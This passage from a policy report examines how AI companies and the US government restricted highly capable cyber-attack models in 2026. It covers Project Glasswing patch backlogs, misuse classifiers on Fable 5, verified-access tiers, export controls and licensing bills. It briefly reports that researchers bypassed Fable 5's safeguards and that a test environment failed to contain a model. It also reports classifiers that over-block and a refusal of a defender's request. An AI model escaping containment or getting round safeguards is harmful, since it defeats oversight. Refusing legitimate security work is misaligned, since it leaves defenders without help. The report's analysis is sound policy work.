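A further objection is that containment takes resources away from preparedness. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argued in its commentary *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (June 2026) that restricting models wastes time, money and attention that should go to patching and better infrastructure. It contrasted the new restrictions with the Trump administration's proposal to cut CISA's 2027 budget by $700 million.

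The proposed cut is a bad sign for American preparedness, but the commentary doesn't connect it to the restrictions. Asking a company to delay a model takes little government money, and no evidence suggests the agency would have kept the $700 million if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone. The June order also called for agencies to prioritise cybersecurity and for wider access to AI-powered defensive tools, although Stimson found those provisions vague.

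Anthropic also combined restriction with preparation in Project Glasswing, donating money and free usage for defensive work. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its programme as a success, and finding flaws is only the first step in fixing them. Still, this restriction is hard to describe as a diversion from defence.

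The argument is more convincing when it is about limited attention. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that focusing on the most advanced models may lead to neglect of basic measures such as secure logins, resistance to phishing and checks on software suppliers. Ministers and chief executives can deal with only so many cyber problems at once, and a dramatic new model interests them more than an overdue password policy. This is plausible, though nobody has measured the size of the effect.

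Stimson's other claim, that restriction concentrates power, is better supported. By choosing the Glasswing partners, Anthropic also decided who would have to wait. Fable 5 passed risky requests to an older model, and at first Anthropic did not tell users when the reason was suspected distillation. Anthropic apologised and made these switches visible two days after the release. The White House's export controls then showed other countries that Washington could cut off their access to American models at any time. Stimson argues that these countries may turn to Chinese models instead, in which case American restrictions would increase the use of models beyond American control.

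Concentrated power may be acceptable in exchange for a brief delay, and Stimson allows that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. But power becomes more concentrated the longer a restriction lasts, because customers and governments come to depend on whoever grants access.

### Teaching AI agents to hack

Some computer scientists think defenders should go further and build AI attackers of their own. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) starts from the economics of crime. Skilled hackers are scarce, so criminals have had to choose between tailored attacks on a few valuable victims and crude automated attacks on thousands. An AI agent can tailor its attack to each victim at very little extra cost.

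Such an agent needn't be reliable, because an attack is profitable when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost of an attempt. If a hypothetical attempt costs $10 and a success brings in $5,000, the criminal makes money as long as more than one attempt in 500 works. At these prices, somebody will attack the small organisations with unusual or badly maintained software that used to be safe because nobody bothered to attack them.

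Zhuo and colleagues doubt that developers can prevent this by restricting their models. Removing exploits from the training data doesn't remove the general reasoning that lets a model invent new ones. A filter that checks single answers can miss an attack made up of harmless-looking steps, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing. They make three proposals:

1. Build tests that cover every stage of an attack and of the defence against it.
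2. Train agents to find vulnerabilities by trial and error on cyber ranges, where it is easy to check whether an exploit worked. Most agents at the time followed fixed procedures that human experts had written.
3. Confine these agents to isolated, audited ranges, and use records of their attacks to train separate agents that only detect, diagnose and repair flaws.

The case for better tests has grown stronger. In February 2026 the best score that Zhuo and colleagues listed on CyberGym was 28.9 per cent, and by August GLM-5.3 had reached 84.5 per cent. The same figures weaken the case for a special effort to create offensive ability, since general progress in AI was already producing plenty of it. Defenders now mostly need access to capable models and staff who can act on the results.

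The third proposal depends on containment. A trained attack agent would be worth stealing, and the Hugging Face incident showed that a test environment can fail to contain an AI model. It may also be hard to build an agent that can only defend, because explaining exactly why a program is vulnerable is already part of an attacker's work. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that keeping such capabilities in responsible hands is a major challenge and suggest technical controls on who can use them.

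Critics might also question whether criminals will adopt AI as quickly as the economics suggest. Saxe notes that AI has been able to help with deceptive messages for several years without transforming attackers' operations, and that skilled teams can already get into almost any organisation with traditional methods. Zhuo and colleagues reply that criminals have often adopted imperfect tools once automation made them cheap.

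The first months after GLM-5.3's release gave both sides some evidence. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. Critical vulnerability disclosures then surged, in what some people called "Black October", and the specialists who respond to attacks came under strain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier judgment but was more nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might undersell the disruption. Public infrastructure had not collapsed. But two months is too short to settle the matter, and the calm might be due to hurried patching, slow criminals or undetected intrusions.

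### A worked example of delay and adaptation

A simple calculation illustrates how delay and adaptation interact, though it is not a forecast. Suppose defenders learn of a new capability in month 0 and begin protecting their systems. The share of targets still unprotected after t months is e^(−rt), where r is the speed of adaptation. Attackers get the capability in month L, and from then on the harm each month is proportional to the unprotected share. Total harm is therefore proportional to e^(−rL)/r.

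Let r be 0.1 a month, so that defenders protect about a tenth of the remaining targets each month and half of all targets after seven months. Let L be five months, roughly the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the arrival of a comparable open-weight model. Total harm is then 6.07 times the harm from a month of attacks with every target unprotected.

| Policy | r (per month) | L (months) | Total harm | Reduction |
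|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 5 | 6.07 | |
| Three-month delay | 0.1 | 8 | 4.49 | 26% |
| Adaptation twice as fast | 0.2 | 5 | 1.84 | 70% |
| Both | 0.2 | 8 | 1.01 | 83% |

Doubling the speed of adaptation helps much more than the three-month delay. It leaves fewer targets exposed when the attacks begin and shortens how long the rest stay exposed. A delay alone would have to last almost a year to help as much.

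Delay cuts a larger share of the harm when adaptation is fast. Three extra months remove 6 per cent of the harm when r is 0.02, 26 per cent when r is 0.1 and 45 per cent when r is 0.2. If nobody adapts, r is zero and the same attacks hit the same unprotected targets three months later. This is the mathematical version of Toner's point that a buffer is worth having if people use it. But the absolute saving falls from 1.57 to 0.83 when r rises from 0.1 to 0.2, because faster adaptation leaves less harm to prevent.

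Actual values of r vary widely. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses an industry figure of about 63 days for the average time software companies take to fix a known vulnerability. On the curve used here, that would be an r of nearly 0.5. A browser that updates itself every week has a much higher r, while a hospital that can't replace an old scanner may have an r close to zero. It is uncertain how much governments can raise r by spending money, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

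The calculation omits the cost of each option. One company can delay a release by three months, though this would somewhat disadvantage the company and the people who would have used the model. Doubling the speed of adaptation might require new staff, equipment and procedures at many thousands of organisations. A government could reasonably choose the delay first because it is cheap and quick to arrange, even though faster adaptation would do more good.

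A better model may find flaws that the previous one missed, which makes some protected targets vulnerable again. Each new capability therefore requires a new delay, whereas a faster update process or a tested backup can help against several in a row. Published fixes also help attackers, so Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them.

The formula also assumes that every target will eventually get protection. If a tenth of them never did, that tenth would account for about half of the total harm over the first five years. The three-month delay would then reduce the total by only 16 per cent, and doubling r for everyone else would reduce it by 35 per cent. Organisations that can't fix their systems need other measures, such as isolating old equipment from the internet or keeping a way to work without that equipment.

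### Who gets delayed

The calculation treats all attackers alike, but a barrier delays only people who have no other way to get the capability. Commey (2026) builds this into a more detailed mathematical model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. A spy agency has other routes to a similar capability, while a small charity's security team has to wait. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, withholding the AI model gives those attackers an advantage. Saxe raises the same objection to restrictions in general.

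Commey doesn't conclude that developers should publish everything. Casual criminals have few alternatives to an openly released model, so they may gain the most from its release. Safeguards that an expert can remove may still be worthwhile if they discourage amateurs.

Giving defenders early access helps only if they finish their work before attackers find a substitute. Commey calculates the probability of this as

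μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which the chosen defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and resourceful attackers (λ = 4), a whole year's head start succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. With the paper's standard assumptions (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95), the figure is about 70 per cent. The length of a delay says little about its value unless one also knows how fast each side moves.

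Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, a head start for defenders followed by open release in 31 per cent, continued control in 18 per cent and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These percentages aren't the probabilities that each policy is best. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, continued control came out best in 32 per cent of cases, almost as often as open weights with safeguards.

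Landolt and colleagues found more support for short delays. They modelled a race between an attacker preparing an exploit and a defender trying to get a patch to users. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, an older AI model, to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and the defender was hardly better off. Withholding Mythos from both sides didn't give the defender an advantage either. Giving it to the defender alone for 168 days reduced the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under immediate public release.

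The exact length of that head start deserves little weight. Landolt and colleagues estimated each model's capabilities using a panel of simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, and the 168-day result covers only two vulnerabilities at a time. More usefully, they found that varying the defender's speed in writing and testing patches changed the outcome more than varying any of the attacker's abilities. Even in an analysis that favours a temporary barrier, much of the benefit depends on how quickly defenders can patch a vulnerability once it is found.

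## Barriers built by AI companies

An AI company that keeps a model on its own servers can offer it only to selected or verified users, or release it to everyone with safeguards that block dangerous requests. Anthropic and OpenAI used both methods in 2026.

Restricted access usually works like this:

1. The company tests a new model before release and finds that it is dangerously good at attacks.
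2. The company picks a group of defenders, or invites people to apply and checks who they are.
3. The defenders use the model to find flaws in their software, and then fix them.
4. The company decides when to offer the model more widely, and in what form.

With Claude Mythos Preview, defenders had about five months from the announcement before attackers could get a comparable model elsewhere.

### Project Glasswing

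Anthropic's launch announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic also let more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software use the model. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

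Starting with software makers was sensible because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the update can protect every customer who installs it, including hospitals and schools that have never heard of Mythos. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The developers of both programs had released patches by the time Anthropic described the flaws.

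Anthropic's 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, all of which it fixed. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

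In June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in 15 countries access to its Mythos model, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The new organisations included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access.

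### From finding to fixing

Anthropic's May update gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, so Mozilla's figure is one of the few available for the partners. The information on open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself, is much better.

Claude first produces a list of suspected flaws. Outside security firms try to reproduce some of them, judge how serious they are and write reports for the software's maintainers. Anthropic also sends some reports without this check, sometimes because the maintainers prefer it. The maintainers must then design, test and release a patch. A post on the security website Openwall (2026) recorded how many flaws had got through this process by 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) published new totals on 2 November.

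| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers released about 23 patches a week. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

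These figures make the situation look somewhat worse than it is. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic misses some patches. Almost two-thirds of the reports went out without an outside check and may include false alarms. Maintainers may also reasonably ignore a minor bug in code that an attacker can't easily reach. But even if the true number of patches were three times the number counted, most of the reported flaws would still be unpatched.

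By November the outside firms had checked 6,376 findings and confirmed about 6,000 of them (94 per cent) as flaws, but maintainers had received reports on only 1,862 of these. Some of the rest were duplicates of known bugs, but Anthropic attributes many of the missing reports to a lack of capacity. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck calculated that 9.8 per cent of all findings had reached a maintainer.

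Sending reports faster wouldn't solve this. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. According to the May update, a serious bug found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include bugs already patched, so if most bugs are still unpatched, the typical delay will be much longer.

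Companies that fix their own code have done better. In May Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, its tool for scanning code and suggesting fixes, had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary public model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the customers' flaws may have been less serious. Still, having engineers who can change the code immediately seems to matter more than having the most powerful model.

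In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic withheld the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. AISI's range results are evidence against that claim, at least for whole attacks, though GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos's results.

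Anthropic had a good reason for withholding details. By convention, researchers wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters calculated from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This proves what Anthropic knew and when, but outsiders can't judge whether the flaws are important until Anthropic publishes the descriptions.

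Project Glasswing gave a useful head start to software makers that had their own security engineers and could send out updates quickly. For most of the open-source flaws it found, the head start was too short. Comparable models were available by September, and two months later 4,458 reported flaws still had no known patch. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April would have been worse, because attackers could have started on the same flaws five months earlier. But at 23 patches a week, a longer delay would not have helped much. Money for maintainers probably would have helped more. In August Anthropic announced a fund of $35 million in free usage for organisations that help secure open-source projects. Free usage can help people write patches faster, but maintainers still have to find time to review them.

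### Safeguards on Claude Fable 5

In May Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to the public. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, which was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but had extra safeguards. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners. The decision to release Fable 5 depended on whether those safeguards were ready, not on how many flaws defenders had fixed.

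The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's replies for signs of misuse. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. If a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, so an attacker got no more help than Opus 4.8 already offered everyone. Anthropic later replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback, so the help available to attackers also rises over time.

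Attackers and defenders often make similar requests, so Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block any request that did not look very clearly safe, including many that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and acknowledges that it was much larger than for any earlier model.

Suppose that one security request in 1,000 is malicious, and that a classifier blocks 99 per cent of malicious requests and 10 per cent of legitimate ones. It will then block about a hundred legitimate requests for every malicious one. Reducing false alarms usually lets more attackers through, unless the company builds a better classifier.

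At launch Anthropic reported that the classifiers had intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. One practitioner told SecurityBrief that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards far more often than that, and that routine terms such as "CVE", the standard label for a publicly listed vulnerability, frequently triggered them. Both accounts can be true because most people don't use Fable 5 for security work. If such work made up 3 per cent of sessions, the classifiers could interrupt every one of those sessions and the overall rate could still be under 5 per cent.

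The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes an incident in which an earlier model refused to help a defender. The newsletter's author was studying a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, which targeted users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, among others. When asked to explain part of the worm, Claude Code refused and pointed the author to an application form for security professionals.

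With Fable 5, Anthropic also began requiring 30-day retention of all business customers' traffic on its Mythos-class models. This helps it detect attacks spread over many requests, but it reduces customers' privacy. A bank or hospital that uses the models on confidential code, for example, has to leave that code with an outside company.

Outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around Fable 5's safeguards without finding one, but people have since bypassed the safeguards in narrower ways. A government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos. Before restoring Fable on 1 July, Anthropic tightened its classifiers, which caused them to flag more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging.

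Anthropic has since relaxed the restrictions. Logan Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, quotes Anthropic as expecting Claude Code users to have about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session with Fable 5.1. That model is allowed to identify vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. This limit is reasonable, since a developer can often fix a flaw without an exploit, but it will matter less as open-weight models get better at writing exploits.

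### Verified access

OpenAI offered access more broadly than Anthropic from the start. In April, while Anthropic was giving about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, OpenAI invited security professionals to verify their identity and apply for more capable tools, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes. People who passed stricter checks could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work.

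The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence, such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks or advanced vulnerability research.

Blue access adds little offensive ability. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0 per cent. OpenAI chose these requests because they were risky, so the test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with ordinary defence. It does show that OpenAI offers wide access to defensive help and keeps most of the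 offensive ability for a smaller group.

Anthropic moved towards a similar system in October, when it expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers and began moving Glasswing members into the highest one. The table gives both companies' terms at the start of December 2026, as stated in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and on OpenAI's help page.

| Access | Who can get it | Main security uses |
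|---|---|---|
| Public Claude models | No special approval | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting alerts |
| Anthropic: Defense | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
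| Public OpenAI models | No special approval | Reviewing code, patching, planning for threats |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests, controlled vulnerability research |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access, because it reviews each of those applications with the US government. An applicant for the Defense tier needs proof of identity, a description of the work and basic account security. For Red Team access, an organisation must also carry out background checks on its staff and show evidence of its expertise.

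OpenAI restricts its newest models further. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but need Red access to get fewer from GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a still more specialised model in November, and even Red customers need separate approval to use it. Neither company lets approved users pass their access on to clients without permission. This makes resale easier to punish, but it also complicates the work of security firms that protect small businesses.

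Verification is most useful against casual criminals, who would rather find another tool than send a passport and a selfie to an AI company. A spy agency could set up a plausible front company or steal an approved user's account. Both AI companies try to make account theft harder, and since September OpenAI has required hardware security keys, physical devices used to log in, on individual Daybreak accounts. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

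### Who gets protected first

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new centre of power in the security industry because they control access to their models. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also need access to the best models. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were among the first Glasswing partners, which gave them an advantage over rivals that had to wait.

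Outsiders can't easily judge whether Anthropic chose well. It declined to name the organisations it added in June, perhaps to avoid telling attackers where to look for newly found flaws. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page gives some reasons for refusing applicants. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, spy agencies or the police. These concerns are sensible but may exclude capable defenders because of the country they work in. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

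At the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this kind of work. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals, and it wouldn't be selling the model to the applicants. It would probably be slower, which is a serious drawback when the head start lasts five months.

A small organisation such as a rural hospital may qualify for Defense Access but may not employ anyone who could use it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a way to help such organisations without giving them the model. A security product runs Mythos in the background on a fixed task and gives the customer only the result, such as an alert or a suggested patch, so the customer cannot ask for an exploit. Claude Security now works this way and, according to Anthropic's *Claude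 Mythos 5.2*, runs on the newest Mythos model.

This is probably the most promising form of restricted access, because it reaches more defenders while exposing less of the model. But an attacker who got hold of somebody else's code could learn a lot from a list of its flaws.

### Models outside the company's control

All these barriers depend on the company keeping its model weights secure, since none of them would apply to a stolen copy. Giving more organisations access also creates more accounts to protect, even if none of those organisations holds the weights.

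Strict safeguards also become harder to justify once another developer releases a comparable model. While Mythos Preview had few equals, it was reasonable to turn away some legitimate security workers to keep it from criminals. After Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, a criminal could download a rough equal of Mythos 5 without approval, while a penetration tester might still be waiting for Anthropic to grant access. Keeping Mythos 5 restricted after that date would do much less to stop attacks, though it could still be reasonable to give defenders a short head start with newer, stronger models.

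## Barriers built by governments

An AI company can restrict only its own models, while a government can restrict every company under its jurisdiction and control what leaves the country. In June 2026 the United States used both powers on its leading AI developers, although at the start of the month President Trump had set up a review system that he called voluntary.

### The order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May. According to PBS, he cancelled the event because he disliked the text and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a revised version without a ceremony on 2 June.

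The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers both preparedness and containment. On the preparedness side, Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, and to form a clearinghouse that would check newly found software flaws and coordinate patches. On the containment side, he told them to design a review that works like this:

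1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model next.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so a public launch could be much later. The order sets no date or condition for the public launch.

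### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, researchers at Amazon found a way to make it identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department sent the company a letter on 12 June ordering it to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

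The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had used a power to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often sends such letters to stop chip makers from supplying particular Chinese customers. It had never used one to cut off every foreigner. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), citing a Reuters report, says the letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models.

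Two of Lutnick's legal claims were new, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, whereas an earlier rule had covered only model weights. He also claimed that letting a foreigner use the model over the internet counted as an export. The Commerce Department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued to overturn the order.

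Anthropic disputed the reason for the order as well. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that GPT-5.5, its own Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But it also reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, had tested Fable's safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong.

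On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 became available again the next day with a stricter filter.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked it to offer the model only to government-approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

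OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent customers' names to the government and that officials responded with feedback. The model had not reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability by OpenAI's standards. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, it had found possible starting points for an exploit but had not produced a working one.

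These limits lasted a week longer than the controls on Anthropic. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that everyone could use GPT-5.6 from 9 July.

### Whether the review is voluntary

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the June order rules out compulsory licensing. But critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan see a licensing regime, which Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, calls "informal" and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls "backdoor".

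The order's text supports the official's account of the review. Section 3(b) calls it a voluntary framework, and a developer that ignores it faces no penalty. The order's clearinghouse deals with flaws in ordinary software, and companies join it voluntarily, although the Stimson Center describes the order as mandating a clearinghouse to coordinate the screening of AI models.

But the official overstated what the order rules out. Section 3(c) says that nothing "in this section" authorises a compulsory licence. Agencies therefore cannot use the review as the legal basis for one, but the clause does not stop them from using other laws. Section 5 leaves all their existing powers intact, including export control. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) makes the same point and considers covered frontier models strong candidates for export controls.

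The review was therefore voluntary, the order to Anthropic was compulsory, and the limit on OpenAI was a request. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market. Ball's word "informal" fits that situation.

### Effects on defenders, foreign users and attackers

Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and those outside the United States waited longer. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so partners could presumably keep working with the older Mythos Preview. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request* reports that OpenAI complied with the government's request but complained that the arrangement kept its best tools from cyber defenders and international partners. No published data show how many flaws went unpatched because of either restriction. The number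 was probably small, since defenders were already finding flaws much faster than they could fix them.

Foreign users lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and so did Americans, although the order was not meant to affect them. Foreign customers also had to consider that they could lose access again. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), an entry in a database of trade restrictions, classes the measure as certainly harmful.

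There is no public evidence that the controls prevented an attack. If Anthropic's tests are right, criminals could do everything in the Amazon report with GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, or with Kimi K2.7, which they could download. The Chinese and Russian intelligence services mentioned in the letter probably had more alternatives than anyone else.

Officials had a reason to act quickly. Fable 5 contained all of Mythos 5's abilities behind its safeguards, so a broad bypass would have given the public the strongest hacking model available. On 12 June they may not have known how narrow Amazon's method was. But they could have learned a lot by trying the same code on a few older models before sending the letter.

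### The rules since June

The government finished its testing framework in August. It briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other selected companies on the details but had no plans to publish them, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the government to publish it. The White House had largely left open-source developers out of the briefings, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

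Keeping some of the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train a model to do badly on them. Secrecy about the threshold or the procedure is harder to justify, because a small developer can't plan a release around rules that only its larger competitors have read. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for verifiable evidence about AI systems in place of trust in institutions.

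On 29 September Trump, who prefers to call AI "super intelligence", published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The accord contains voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). No Chinese company signed, so the accord doesn't cover the developers of the strongest open-weight models.

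Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that its members include the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary. The force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

In early December 2026, no American law required developers to get approval before releasing a model. But the Commerce Department could send another letter like the one of 12 June unless a court or Congress stopped it.

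### Licensing before release

Some officials wanted a licensing system. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, proposed treating AI models like new medicines, which companies must prove safe before selling. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes this as one of several highly restrictive ideas that officials floated after Mythos.

The Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for a particular use after the maker has tested it, usually in three phases of human trials. This takes years, but the drug stays the same afterwards. An AI model can become more dangerous after approval if someone writes a better agentic attack framework for it. Harm from a model also comes mainly from people who want to cause it, so a tester has to imitate a determined attacker instead of observing ordinary users.

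AI licensing would also have to be faster than drug licensing, because a licence that took two years would be useless against open-weight models that are four to seven months behind the frontier. AI tests can be much faster than drug trials. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to complete the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, although the institute had spent five months building it. A regulator with good tests ready could assess a model within weeks.

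*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three versions of such a system that members of Congress have proposed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before an advanced model's release | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
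| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government staff inside AI companies | Federal safety standards, for internal use as well as release | Two Democrats and a Republican |

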